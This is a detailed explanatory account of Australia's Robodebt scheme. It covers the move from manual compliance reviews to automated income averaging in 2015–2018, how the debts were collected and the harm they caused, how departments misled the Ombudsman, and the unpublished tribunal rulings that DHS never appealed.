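DHS staff tested the process manually in May and June 2015 because the online system was still being built. They tested it on 1,000 recipients and then on another 1,600. About 60 per cent did not respond when DHS tried to contact them, a much higher share than was assumed in the budget forecast. Because DHS would average the income of anyone who did not reply, the result suggested that most of the scheme's debts would be based on averaged income.

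Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Campbell, but an email in November 2015 recorded Withnell's decision not to send it to her. The Royal Commission said that Campbell might have preferred to hear the results orally, or staff might have been afraid to give her bad news. It thought neither explanation reflected well on her management.

On 1 July 2015, without waiting for an evaluation, DHS started the PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention program, which the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists as the first version of Robodebt. Staff still handled the cases, but they could now raise a debt from the tax data alone if a recipient did not respond. The use of averaging rose sharply. DHS had therefore removed the most important check, confirmation of the figures by an employer or the recipient, a year before it automated the calculation.

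Taylor, who worked on the program, became concerned that staff could not get all the information they needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate the debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and the internal help desk, then her director and assistant director. DSS was also warned around that time. The Royal Commission was satisfied that Wilson and two colleagues attended a meeting on 9 March 2016 at which a DHS manager showed slides disclosing the use of averaging. DHS still went ahead with the online version four months later.

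### What the online system replaced

The Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) began as a limited release on 11 July 2016. The last part of that release involved about 1,000 people. DHS opened the system fully in September, although it had not properly evaluated the pilot or the manual program and knew of several unresolved faults. The new process followed broadly the same sequence as the old compliance reviews, but software or the recipient now carried out most of the steps.

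#### Matching the records

The process still began by comparing the income employers had reported to the ATO with the income recipients had declared to Centrelink. Previously, DHS selected the files most likely to contain a large overpayment, and a compliance officer read each one before deciding whether to pursue it. The officer could see, for instance, that two employer names belonged to the same business.

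DHS now planned to work through the whole backlog without that initial staff check. The OCI sometimes failed to match two names for the same employer, so it counted the same wages twice. It also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared and treated some allowances wrongly. Each fault could create or enlarge a discrepancy before the recipient was contacted.

#### The first letter

A compliance officer used to contact the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. DHS replaced this contact with a letter telling the recipient to go online and check the employer's figures. DHS deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letter, based on "behavioural insights" about how to make people respond online. Compliance officers had instructions to send anyone who still got through back to the website. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*,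 minimising contact with staff was vital to the savings.

The letters contained phrases such as "You need to tell us", which made a reply sound compulsory. But DHS did not issue them as formal demands under the Social Security (Administration) Act, and it seems not to have considered what legal power it had to ask for the information.

DHS sent a different letter to some people it had flagged as vulnerable and offered them a review with staff assistance. But it decided that some of its vulnerability flags, including those for released prisoners and people with major caring responsibilities, were not relevant to these reviews. For at least part of the scheme, it also excluded people who had only past flags from this help.

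#### When the time to reply ran out

Before the OCI, a compliance officer could write to an employer and require payroll records if a recipient had not produced payslips. Under the OCI, the system skipped this step and averaged the recipient's income if they missed the deadline.

This was particularly dangerous for people who had stopped receiving benefits. DHS wrote to the postal address or myGov account (the government's online message service) it had on file, although the income could be several years old. Many people had moved or no longer checked myGov for messages from Centrelink. The system treated them the same as people who had read the letter and ignored it.

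#### Replying online

An officer could discuss a confusing payslip with a recipient and ask for something clearer. On the OCI website, the recipient saw the employer's name, a total income and a period of employment, and had to confirm or correct them. DHS had not tested these screens with users, and did not plan to until 2017. People struggled to upload their information, and the site sometimes stopped working. Compliance officers also had trouble with the system.

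Confirming a correct annual total could be as harmful as not replying. The worker who lost a job after ten fortnights could receive the false $7,200 debt just by confirming the total on the screen and leaving the dates unchanged.

#### Defaulting to the average

If someone provided pay details for only part of the period, the OCI could also use averaged tax data for the rest. Previously, an officer was supposed to try every other way of finding the person's actual income before using averages.

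The software had some rules for different circumstances, but it could check only for what its designers had anticipated. An officer looking at the same worker's file might have wondered why someone with a steady wage had claimed unemployment benefits from November. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the OCI as a set of business rules that was "extremely rigid" once coded.

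#### The debt notice

Before the OCI, an officer finished a review by entering fortnightly earnings into a calculation tool and deciding whether the result showed a debt. The OCI calculated the amount automatically, and DHS designed it to add the 10 per cent penalty automatically too. The notice did not explain the calculation, so a recipient could not easily tell that DHS had averaged their income or which fortnights it had got wrong.

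The Royal Commission, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), found that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the OCI phase, and that DHS issued debts based on incorrect or wrongly applied data without any review. The finding covers only the OCI phase, since staff had handled cases in the earlier manual program and the government restored a manual step in 2017.

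By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people subject to the OCI (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging, according to DHS's own figures. DHS had good reason to expect a majority, because about 60 per cent of people in the pilot had not replied. Those who confirmed their annual income online, or sent incomplete information, could only add to the number with averaged debts.

### Payslips from five years earlier

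The law still required DHS to establish that a debt existed, but in practice recipients now had to show that it did not. A Senate committee examined the change in 2017 and concluded, in the *Data matching* chapter of its report, that the checking of ATO income against fortnightly payments had "largely been outsourced" to recipients.

Asking recipients for information was reasonable in itself. Compliance officers had always done it, and many people could explain a discrepancy faster than an employer could. The difficulty arose when recipients had no proof. A person who received a letter in September 2016 about the 2010–11 financial year would have needed to show what they had earned between five and six years earlier. When they declared that income, nobody had told them they might need to prove it again so much later. At least when the scheme began, DHS's website advised people to keep payslips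 for only six months.

Some employers had since closed, and others were unhelpful. Some people did not want to contact a former boss with whom they had fallen out, or were embarrassed to reveal that they had received benefits. DHS could have used its legal powers to obtain the records, but it shifted the work to recipients, who could only ask for them. It then treated the absence of payslips as grounds for a debt.

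Under the new process, DHS also accepted an employer's annual figure over the recipient's own fortnightly reports unless the recipient could produce further evidence. It now treated unconfirmed tax data as the primary source of information about income, which the Royal Commission regarded as the scheme's most significant departure from earlier practice.

### Twenty thousand a year and 20,000 a week

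DHS compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year. The Royal Commission found that DHS began sending about 20,000 notifications a week after the full release of the OCI in September 2016. At that rate, it could contact everyone in the original backlog of 866,857 cases in about 43 weeks instead of 43 years.

Accounts of the scheme differ on whether the weekly figure refers to letters or debts. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* describes an effort to raise as many debts, "or 'compliance interventions'", in a week as DHS usually made in a year. But the two terms are not interchangeable, because the Royal Commission used "interventions" to mean reviews, which could end without a debt.

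The figure of 20,000 a week almost certainly counts first letters rather than debts. If it counted debts, DHS would have raised 260,000 in the thirteen weeks from about October to December 2016. But the 99,404 people with averaged debts in late January 2017 were 76 per cent of those DHS counted as subject to the OCI, which implies a total of only about 131,000 people. That total is also well below 260,000 letters, so it probably excludes reviews that were still open, or DHS did not send 20,000 letters every week.

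DHS said that about 80 per cent of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 eventually led to a debt. At that rate, a week with 20,000 letters would have led to about 16,000 debts. The weekly letters are often compared with the 20,000 reviews that compliance officers had previously completed in a year, but a letter was only the start of the process. Even so, nine days of letters would have led to more than 20,000 debts.

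## 2016 to 2018: debt collection, public complaints and the redesigns

A recipient could face a debt collector's demand about eight weeks after the first letter. Glenn described the case of a student he called Ms C, who had reported varying wages from several casual jobs. Her first letter came on 14 October 2016. She agreed online that the annual totals were correct, and the OCI produced a debt of $4,386.09. On 2 November she asked DHS to reassess it. On 9 December a collection agency demanded that she pay the whole amount immediately, and she eventually agreed to pay $500 and then $80 a week. In January 2017 DHS reassessed the debt manually and reduced it to $507.55.

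### How the government collected the money

About 40 per cent of people with OCI debts were still on benefits, according to *Debt recovery*, a chapter of the Senate committee's 2017 report. DHS could deduct instalments from those benefits without going to court. A community legal centre in Launceston told the committee that the standard deduction was 15 per cent of the benefit. At that rate, a person on $500 a fortnight would lose $75 each time and take nearly four years to pay off a false debt of $7,200.

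DHS said it would accept as little as $5 a week in repayments, but people had to contact it to negotiate. The committee heard of a man on a disability pension who was having dialysis and could not read or write. He was paying $50 a fortnight, lived on $125 a week and had to borrow from a friend.

DHS asked former recipients to pay or agree to a repayment plan. If they did not respond, it could pass the debt to one of two private agencies, Dun and Bradstreet or Probe Group. In March 2017 DHS told the committee that it referred about 10 per cent of all its debts to collectors, and in May it said about 20 per cent. It referred 56,504 of the debts raised under the scheme between July 2016 and February 2017, or 42 per cent. About 5,000 people learned that they had a debt only when a collector contacted them, because DHS had sent its letters to the wrong postal address or online account.

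The agencies earned a commission on what they recovered, while the ATO paid its collectors a flat fee for each case. When the committee asked DHS why it used commissions, DHS said only that the practice was long-standing. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* puts the payments to three firms between 2015 and 2021 at $11,609,795. It also notes that the Royal Commission saw a conflict between the commission incentive and the firms' duties to the people they contacted. Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that collectors had reason to mention every enforcement power Centrelink held. Some people felt pressure to borrow or withdraw their retirement savings early to pay.

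Debt collectors handled nearly 300,000 debts and recovered little more than 10 cents in the dollar, according to The New Daily's *Call for debt collectors to pay up as Robodebt fallout grows* (2023). Over the life of the scheme, the government recovered about $751 million, or roughly 43 cents for every dollar it unlawfully claimed, so most of that money probably came from deductions, seizures and people paying DHS directly. About 381,000 of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts paid something.

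The government also took money from tax refunds and bank accounts, according to the Federal Court of Australia. In late 2016 Parliament removed the six-year time limit on recovering social security debts and allowed DHS, in some circumstances, to stop people with unpaid debts from leaving the country. In June 2018 Michael Keenan, who had become Minister for Human Services in December 2017, approved a proposal to use these travel bans for Robodebts. According to the Attorney-General's Department, he commented, "We can go harder with this measure." That year DHS also began charging interest on more of the debts.

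Many debts also included the 10 per cent recovery fee. Until early 2017 the OCI added it automatically if a person did not respond or said that no personal factors had affected their reporting. The first letters, from July 2016, warned of the fee but did not mention that people with a reasonable excuse could avoid it. DHS added this information to the initial letter in August but left it out of the reminders and debt notices, so a person who had missed the initial letter had little chance of learning about the exception.

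### Collection during a dispute

In 2016, disputing a debt did not reliably stop DHS from collecting it. Ms B, another complainant in Glenn's report, obtained a reassessment and extra time to find her documents, but a collection agency still contacted her for payment. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare organisations, told the Senate committee that DHS had deducted money from the benefits of people who were disputing their debts.

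DHS changed this practice in early 2017. It told the committee that it would pause recovery when someone sought a reassessment or an appeal, and that collectors had to return disputed debts to the department. In mid-February it recalled all the OCI debts it had sent to collectors. But the Parliament of Australia noted that a person might not know they could have a debt sent back. The pause also did not help people who paid without disputing their debts. A charity told the committee about a man in Whyalla, South Australia, who did not understand how he could owe $1,600 but "felt resigned to paying it".

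In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme still thought it necessary to recommend that staff not start or continue recovering a debt while it was in dispute, unless the law expressly allowed them to.

### The complaints of December 2016

Public criticism grew through December 2016, three months after the full release of the OCI. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about OCI debts between November 2016 and March 2017. The cases that Glenn published show how averaging had inflated individual debts:

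| Complainant | What happened | Original debt | After reassessment |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ms B | DHS wrote to her parents' address, which she had left years earlier | $1,441.64 | $267.51 |
| Ms C | She accepted the annual totals for several casual jobs | $4,386.09 | $507.55 |
| Ms D | She had payslips but could not work out how to enter them online | $2,203.24 | $332.21 |
| Ms G | She missed letters in an online account she had set up for Medicare | $2,914.20 | $610.07 |
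| Ms H | The tax data showed a full year in a job she had left in November | $5,874.53 | $0 |
| Mr S | He confirmed the annual total for irregular shifts as a security guard | $3,777.43 | $0 |

Together these debts fell from $20,597 to $1,717. The six people had all complained, so their cases cannot show how large the error was across the scheme. They are relevant, though, to a dispute from that period about the scheme's "error rate". DHS had said that about 80 per cent of its letters led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent errors. Glenn rejected that label because a similar share of the old manual reviews had ended without a debt and DHS was entitled to ask about a discrepancy. He was right about the 20 per cent, but the figure did not show whether the remaining debts were correct. Four of the six people in the table still owed something after reassessment, so their cases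 would count as debts in DHS's statistics even though the original amounts were at least four times what they owed.

DHS reported that complaints amounted to less than one per cent of the OCI letters it had sent. This figure was probably too low, because DHS often reassessed a debt without recording a complaint. It also apparently did not treat Ms C's email to the Minister for Social Services as a complaint, although she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts.

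### Phone lines and frontline staff

Because DHS had left the compliance helpline off its letters, people called Centrelink's general numbers and waited a long time. Mr J called about a debt of $92.28. After 47 minutes, a staff member told him there seemed to be a mistake and he did not need to do anything. He called the helpline the same day to confirm this, but after 20 minutes the officer could not. Two days later he received a demand for payment. He called again and, after half an hour, was advised to visit a service centre. There he tried the website, which kept crashing. DHS later removed the debt but refused him compensation because it found he had suffered no financial loss.

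Staff on the general lines were poorly equipped to help callers. DHS had given its detailed training to the specialist compliance teams, and many recipients' files had notes instructing staff to send callers back to their online accounts. To handle the demand, DHS hired short-term employees who, according to Schneider, lacked the necessary expertise.

Some employees told managers that the problem went beyond waiting times. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with the concerns in the January 2017 email from Taylor, the compliance officer, or with those of another whistleblower. Other public servants, whom the Commission did not name, felt silenced, and The Mandarin reports that some left the public service.

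DHS analysed its complaints that month and identified confusing letters, uncertainty about what to do next and calls to the wrong phone line. These were real problems, and DHS could fix them without reconsidering how it calculated debts.

### Tudge's media strategy

Alan Tudge, Minister for Human Services since February 2016, had promised to crack down on people who broke the welfare rules. He returned from leave in early January 2017 to daily criticism of the scheme. His former media adviser, Rachelle Miller, told the Royal Commission that he asked for the Centrelink files of people who had complained in the media. Details from some of those files then went to journalists to "correct the record", as The New Daily's *‘Shut this story down’* (2023) reports.

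The best-known case involved Andie Fox, a blogger who described her dealings with Centrelink in a newspaper article in late February 2017. Tudge's office gave her personal information to a journalist at The Canberra Times, who used it in an article disputing her account. According to Crikey, Tudge said he had legal advice that the Social Security Act permitted the disclosure, and the Australian Federal Police decided not to investigate.

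Even if disclosing recipients' information was lawful, it gave other recipients a reason to keep quiet. The Royal Commission concluded that Tudge had used the information to distract from and discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of his power as minister. It thought the abuse worse because many of the people concerned were vulnerable and depended on his department for their income.

DHS media staff repeated prepared lines. The Royal Commission found that the people who approved these lines did not check them for accuracy, because they were more concerned with getting the criticism "shut down as quickly as possible".

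### Harm and deaths

People lost money they needed for daily expenses, spent weeks looking for old records and lived with the accusation that they had taken money dishonestly. Ms C told the minister that she had missed shifts because she spent hours on the phone to Centrelink, and had then lost her job because of the stress. She later stopped dealing with Centrelink.

Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. The Royal Commission knew of a number of these deaths and heard evidence from bereaved mothers. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two suicides to which the families believed the scheme had contributed. In 2026 Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia wrote that there were "many documented cases" of deaths connected to the assertion of a Robodebt. He was approving a settlement that included some bereaved relatives, so he did not have to decide what had caused any individual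 death. The general connection is therefore well established, but there is no reliable count of the deaths, and a debt notice may have been one of several causes in a particular case.

DHS's response to one of these deaths is better documented. A recipient named Cauzzo had told DHS in September 2015 that he had anxiety and depression, and had reported suicidal thoughts. DHS should have put a vulnerability flag on his file but did not. After his death, Tudge asked for an investigation, and DHS examined whether staff had followed procedure. The Royal Commission called this superficial and said it should have found the missing flag. The Commission concluded from an exchange between Campbell and her deputy, Malisa Golightly, that their main concern was to distance the death from the OCI. Neither department reviewed the scheme as a whole in response to any of the deaths.

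### What the Ombudsman examined

The Ombudsman's office began an own motion investigation in January 2017, and Glenn published the results on 10 April. He examined the accuracy of OCI debts, the recovery fee, the letters and website, the help available to recipients, and how DHS had planned the project. He did not examine the policy behind the scheme or the use of private debt collectors.

He criticised DHS for not telling people clearly that it would average their income, and for testing the system too little and releasing it too quickly. He also found that it was unreasonable to expect people to find evidence from several years earlier, and that 21 days was not always enough time to reply.

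Glenn recommended that DHS:

- put the helpline number on the first page of the letter and explain averaging there
- reassess the recovery fee in certain cases
- give more people the help it reserved for vulnerable recipients
- help people who had trouble finding evidence of their earnings
- evaluate the system before extending it

He also suggested that DHS check a large sample of OCI debts and use its own powers to get records from an employer or bank when a recipient had genuinely tried to get them and failed.

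However, he wrote that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". The OCI could calculate the correct debt if a recipient entered correct fortnightly earnings, but the amount might be wrong if the information was incomplete.

Glenn reasoned that officials decide on the best information they have and can decide again if they get more. But this did not settle the legal question of whether an average alone could establish a debt, and tribunal members were already finding in individual cases that it could not.

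The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since summarised Glenn's report as finding that the OCI complied with legislation and policy. The Royal Commission read it more narrowly and held that it did not answer the objections to averaging. Glenn's qualification about incomplete information supports the narrower reading.

### How the departments misled the Ombudsman

DSS knew that the investigation covered the scheme's compliance with legislation. The Attorney-General's Department sets out the Royal Commission's account of what followed:

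1. On 16 January 2017 Serena Wilson and two other DSS officers, Catherine Halbert and Emma Kate McGuirk, met the Ombudsman's staff. They did not mention the 2014 legal advice against averaging.
2. Two days later McGuirk asked Anne Pulford, an author of that advice, for a new opinion. Pulford now advised that DHS could rely on averaged data as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this was wrong, that Pulford probably knew so, and that pressure from McGuirk had influenced her.
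3. On 19 February Louise MacLeod, a senior officer in the Ombudsman's office, asked DSS for the legal basis of averaging. DSS staff prepared to send both opinions, but on 23 February Wilson decided to withhold the one from 2014.
4. DHS had separately given the Ombudsman the minute that Morrison signed in 2015, which mentioned a need for legislation. MacLeod asked DSS about this on 24 February.
5. On 1 March DSS sent both opinions, with the false explanation that DHS had adjusted the process after the first one. It withheld the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that they had considered essentially the same scheme.

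DHS was hiding its own doubts about the scheme's legality. It had no legal advice on its use of averaging until its acting secretary, Jackson, requested some on 6 January. The Royal Commission found that Campbell stopped this work because she feared the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. By then, DHS lawyers had produced only weak arguments for averaging. Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, knew that their draft opinions fell within the Ombudsman's request but did not ensure DHS handed them over.

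Finn Pratt, the DSS secretary, gave the last assurance in a letter published with Glenn's report. He stated that the scheme was operating in line with legislative requirements, but had not asked whether his department had advice on the point. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight.

The Royal Commission concluded that the two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office and had blocked one of the best opportunities to end the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not find corrupt conduct by Halbert, Musolino or Campbell.

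Deception only partly explains the outcome. More than a month before publication, the Ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice, a contradictory opinion by one of the same lawyers and a ministerial minute that mentioned new legislation. It could have sought independent legal advice or reported that the question was unresolved.

### How ministers used the report

Tudge defended the scheme on the day the report came out. In a tweet reproduced in Junkee's *An Independent Report Has Slammed Centrelink’s “Deficient” Robo-Debt System*, he wrote that the report "shows system calculates debt accurately" and that the government would adopt its recommendations on usability. He left out the report's condition that the information had to be complete. The Royal Commission found that he knew the report did not answer the basic objections to the scheme and that he used its wording to deflect them.

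Both departments also cited the report, including the statement in Pratt's letter, as evidence that the scheme was lawful. This made DSS's own assurance appear to have the Ombudsman's authority. When Keenan took over as minister, his officials gave him the report's executive summary and a briefing that attributed conclusions to the report that it did not contain. He told the Royal Commission that he had relied on it.

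### Employment Income Confirmation

DHS replaced the OCI in February 2017 with Employment Income Confirmation (EIC). The new letters were clearer. They included the helpline number, though only on the second page, and asked people to "confirm or update" their income, to show that they could change it. DHS sent the first letter and first reminder by registered post, gave people 28 days to reply instead of 21, and tried to phone those who did not finish the review. Recipients no longer needed a myGov account. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on online services, helped with the redesign, and DHS tested it with 26 users.

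DHS also sent more of the complicated cases to an officer and stopped adding the recovery fee automatically when someone did not reply. It required a manual step before calculating a debt from an average.

Averaging nevertheless remained the default. From February to August 2017 DHS suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. Otherwise DHS still averaged the income of anyone who accepted the tax figure or did not enter earnings for every fortnight. Tudge dealt with ACOSS's complaints about how the system worked, but the Royal Commission found that he did nothing about its objections to averaging or to making recipients disprove their debts.

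Campbell had also brought in the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to help with the scheme's operational problems. By June 2017 PwC had almost finished a critical report. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell decided DHS should not receive it, because its account of the scheme's defects would damage the department's reputation and her own.

### Check and Update Past Income

The last version, Check and Update Past Income (CUPI), began in September 2018. By then DHS no longer expected people to complete almost all reviews online, and recipients could phone and speak to someone about their case. Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell as DHS secretary, said the government did not want to employ more public servants for this work. DHS therefore used temporary staff from labour hire companies.

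DHS kept averaging as its fallback for calculating debts. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a Services Australia instruction page for staff, the agency used averaging when differences between a recipient's reported income and the ATO's data remained unexplained. The page lists CUPI among the versions of the scheme.

### Whether human checking returned

The redesigns brought back human contact. A recipient who found the letter, called the helpline and had their payslips was more likely to get a correct result than in 2016, and this must have prevented some false debts.

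The older check had depended less on the recipient because an officer could get payroll records from the employer. The manual step in EIC came after the recipient had failed to provide an explanation, and the officer could then use an average without first finding the missing fortnightly figures.

Ms H's case shows that a debt could still be wrong after an officer had reviewed it. In November 2016 a compliance officer reviewed her debt and wrongly decided that she had worked for her employer all year. Centrelink had contacted that employer in December 2010, and Centrelink's own records confirmed that she had left the month before. A second manual reassessment reduced the debt to zero two months after the officer's review.

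Under EIC, the worker who lost a job after ten fortnights would have had a better chance of receiving the letter and correcting the dates. But if they still did not reply, an officer who followed the process would have had only the annual total and would have raised the same false debt.

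## 2017 to 2019: tribunal appeals that did not stop the scheme

If an internal review left a debt in place, the recipient could appeal to the AAT, an independent tribunal that could replace the department's decision with its own. AAT members began questioning averaged debts in 2016, and Justice Murphy counted about 29 decisions that had rejected averaging by 30 May 2017.

The Royal Commission's fuller count covers 2016 to 2022. In a speech as the tribunal's president, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024) reports that 431 first-tier decisions questioned the legal basis for averaging, while about 114 accepted it in the circumstances of the case. The tribunal therefore questioned averaging in nearly four out of five of these decisions.

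Other sources give different totals. As minister for government services, Shorten gave Parliament a figure of 424 (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney 2026) refers to about 210 decisions. That number probably includes only those in which the member called the debts unlawful, since others found only that DHS had not shown its calculation to be accurate.

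### Carney's decision of 8 March 2017

Terry Carney, a law professor and AAT member, made five decisions about these debts, the first on 8 March 2017. He later published some of the most detailed criticism of Robodebt.

First-tier hearings normally went ahead with only the recipient present. Carney wanted to hear DHS's legal case, so he used a power in the AAT's statute to require submissions on particular questions of law, and he invited DHS to the hearing. DHS did not attend. According to Kyrou, its written submissions skipped two of the questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

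Carney set aside the debt. He held that averaged tax data was not enough to prove an overpayment, and so could not create a debt in law. He explained the rules behind this conclusion more fully in his academic work.

The first rule concerns who has to prove the debt. A tribunal re-examining the facts has no formal burden of proof like a court's, but one side still loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Carney (2020) reads *McDonald*, the 1984 Full Federal Court decision, as placing this "practical onus" on Centrelink. LSJ's *Bringing robo-debts before the law* explains that the department could not pass it to the alleged debtor.

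The evidence also had to concern the right period, and an annual total from the ATO did not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Carney argues that the stigma of a welfare debt justifies the stricter Briginshaw standard of proof.

In 2017, a Senate committee recommended that Centrelink resume responsibility for obtaining earnings records. Carney (2018) argued in *The New Digital Future for Welfare* that the law had never relieved Centrelink of that responsibility.

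He applied the same view in his decision. According to the Attorney-General's Department, he directed DHS to recalculate the debt without averaging, using fortnightly salary records that it could obtain under its statutory powers. Compliance officers had worked this way before 2015. Following the direction in every case would have required DHS to restore the check it had removed to make the scheme affordable.

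### How few debts reached the tribunal

Robodebt produced about 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney. Only a tiny fraction came before anyone outside the department.

| Stage | Number | Share of debts |
|---|---:|---:|
| People sent a first letter | roughly 660,000 to 1 million | – |
| Debts raised | 794,000 | 100% |
| Internal reviews | unknown | unknown |
| AAT applications | unknown | unknown |
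| First-tier AAT decisions on averaging | about 545 | 0.07% |
| Decisions questioning averaging | 431 | 0.05% |
| Court rulings on appeals from those decisions | 0 | 0% |

The range for first letters in the table is an estimate. About 80 per cent of the letters DHS sent in late 2016 led to a debt. Under Employment Income Confirmation, the version that began in 2017, about 52 per cent of the people who received a letter ended up with a debt. Applying these rates to the 526,000 people with debts gives the range. The real number could fall outside it because the rates do not cover every version of the scheme.

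Nobody knows how many people asked for an internal review, because DHS did not label Robodebt cases in its files. Staff had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously regular fortnightly earnings to identify the tribunal cases for the Royal Commission. Carney writes that doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible. We therefore cannot tell how many people won at internal review, or how many lost and gave up.

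The 545 decisions on averaging amount to about one for every 1,460 debts. According to Carney, one in 2,000 debts reached external review, which is close to the ratio for the 431 decisions alone. Some appeals may have been settled or withdrawn before a decision, so a few more people may have gone to the tribunal.

The total of 794,000 is probably too broad for this comparison because it includes debts that DHS calculated from payslips, though Carney describes all the debts as legally unfounded. The tribunal examined one in 1,040 of the averaged debts by Cressie's figure of about 567,000, and one in 860 of the 470,000 debts the government conceded in 2020. On any of these counts, an independent person considered averaging in at most slightly more than one debt in a thousand.

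### Why most people did not appeal

Many recipients never learned of the debt or could not tell that DHS had averaged their income. Those who objected had to go through two internal reviews before they could apply to the AAT, first by the original decision-maker and then by an authorised review officer. The law required only the second, but Carney writes that DHS in practice insisted on both.

The department's standard for an internal review is 49 days, and some have taken much longer. A collector could demand payment about eight weeks after the first letter, as one did from Ms C, whose case is in Glenn's report for the Ombudsman. Even if she had asked for a review on the day the letter arrived, a review that met the standard could have taken seven of those weeks.

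People also had trouble getting their debts reviewed. Schneider reports evidence to the Royal Commission that Centrelink refused to review some debts without payslips or bank statements. This put the burden of proof on recipients at the first stage of appeal, although Carney had said they did not bear it. Carney also describes DHS staff delaying or avoiding a final "decision" in the legal sense. Without one, a person had no right to external review and could only keep dealing with the department.

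Murphy pointed to the "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between recipients and the government. Appealing to the tribunal was free and informal, but it took time, confidence and some idea of what might be wrong with the debt, so a person with a debt of a few hundred dollars could reasonably decide to pay.

Legal help might have made up for some of this by turning one person's appeal into a test case. The blog barnoldlaw (2018) quotes the summary of an article in which Carney listed reasons the legal system had not stopped Robodebt, including a shortage of free legal help for such cases and Centrelink's practice of settling potential test cases. A settlement could give the recipient everything they wanted while leaving the method in use for everyone else.

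### Each ruling settled one debt

An AAT decision settled only the case being appealed and did not bind other tribunal members, so DHS could lose an appeal and keep averaging other people's incomes.

DHS justified this partly by pointing out that tribunal members disagreed. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The 114 decisions accepting averaging show some disagreement, but some of them may not have contradicted Carney, because averaging can be correct where a person's pay was steady.

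Even if the members were truly divided, that was a reason to get an authoritative answer. DHS did not seek one and continued with the minority view.

### The tribunal did not publish the decisions

The AAT did not routinely publish first-tier decisions, partly to protect recipients' privacy. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission saw no obvious reason why the AAT could not have published the important social security decisions with the names removed.

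Because the rulings were not published, journalists, recipients and recipients' lawyers did not have access to them. The Ombudsman, whose office had investigated the scheme in 2017, also seems not to have known about them.

Tribunal members also did not generally know that colleagues had rejected averaging, or that DHS had let those decisions stand. The lack of appeals suggested that the department's own lawyers thought the reasoning in those decisions was correct. Some of the members who accepted averaging might have decided differently if they had known this.

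DHS was the only party that knew about all the cases. The Australian government must act as a "model litigant", which means conducting legal disputes fairly. DHS therefore had to use its best endeavours to help the tribunal reach its decision, including by telling members about relevant arguments for the other side. It did not mention the earlier rulings in later cases. The Commonwealth told the Royal Commission that this omission did not breach its obligation, but the Commission disagreed.

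### Why no appeal reached a court

A DHS lawyer reviewed the decision of 8 March 2017 and found no error of law and no grounds for an appeal. A second lawyer agreed. According to Kyrou, DHS lawyers reached the same view of other first-tier losses. Elizabeth Bundy, the DHS manager in charge of appeals, accepted at the Royal Commission that failing to appeal amounted to admitting that Carney's decision was correct.

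Fear of publicity was also a reason for not pursuing an appeal in at least one case. In May 2018 a DHS lawyer advised against challenging a decision of 4 May because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The lawyer saw a risk that it would undermine the scheme's whole approach. DSS then discontinued an appeal in that case.

The Royal Commission also considered a more generous explanation, that the departments had wanted to spare recipients further litigation. It doubted this because sparing recipients did not seem to have been the main concern of the lawyer who wrote the May 2018 advice. Even if the concern was genuine, the government's litigation rules required officials to weigh it against wider interests, including whether a whole programme was lawful.

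Carney believes that the failure to appeal was deliberate throughout. The 2018 advice is strong evidence of this for the case it concerned, but weaker evidence for the earlier cases, where the lawyers may have thought that DHS had lost on the law. If so, not appealing was defensible, but DHS had no good reason to continue averaging.

Recipients who had won had no reason to appeal, so only the government could take their cases further. Because it did not appeal, whatever its motive, the rulings most damaging to averaging ended at the first tier, in private, and no court had to consider them.

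### Which officials knew

DHS and DSS had a procedure for deciding how to respond to individual AAT decisions, but no system for reviewing them together, so nobody was responsible for identifying that dozens of tribunal members had made the same legal point. DHS was also supposed to report significant legal issues to the Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees the government's legal work, but it did not report any of the AAT decisions on Robodebt.

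The most important ruling nevertheless reached people with the authority to act on it. On 19 April 2017 Bundy sent Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, a summary of AAT decisions about the OCI. On 18 May she sent an updated version, which included Carney's decision and a note that DHS had no grounds to appeal.

Bundy had not read the decision itself. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), her branch had 400 staff and there were 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. The decision was on a short list of cases about a programme then under intense public criticism, though no manager could have read every tribunal decision. Musolino later accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring the legal issues in AAT decisions.

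On 20 July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks made a similar legal argument against the scheme at an administrative law conference. A DHS employee in the audience emailed Musolino summaries as Hanks spoke, and that evening Musolino sent a version to Kathryn Campbell, then secretary of DHS. The Royal Commission was concerned by Campbell's apparent lack of interest.

Her successor, Renée Leon, did ask questions. In February 2018 Musolino told her about one of Carney's decisions, and Leon replied, "Did we make an error?" Musolino sent her the decision and advised that DHS had made no error, because it had relied on the information available at the time. Leon asked more than once whether the programme was lawful, and Musolino assured her that it was. The Royal Commission found that Leon, who was new to the job, could reasonably rely on her chief counsel's advice about AAT decisions.

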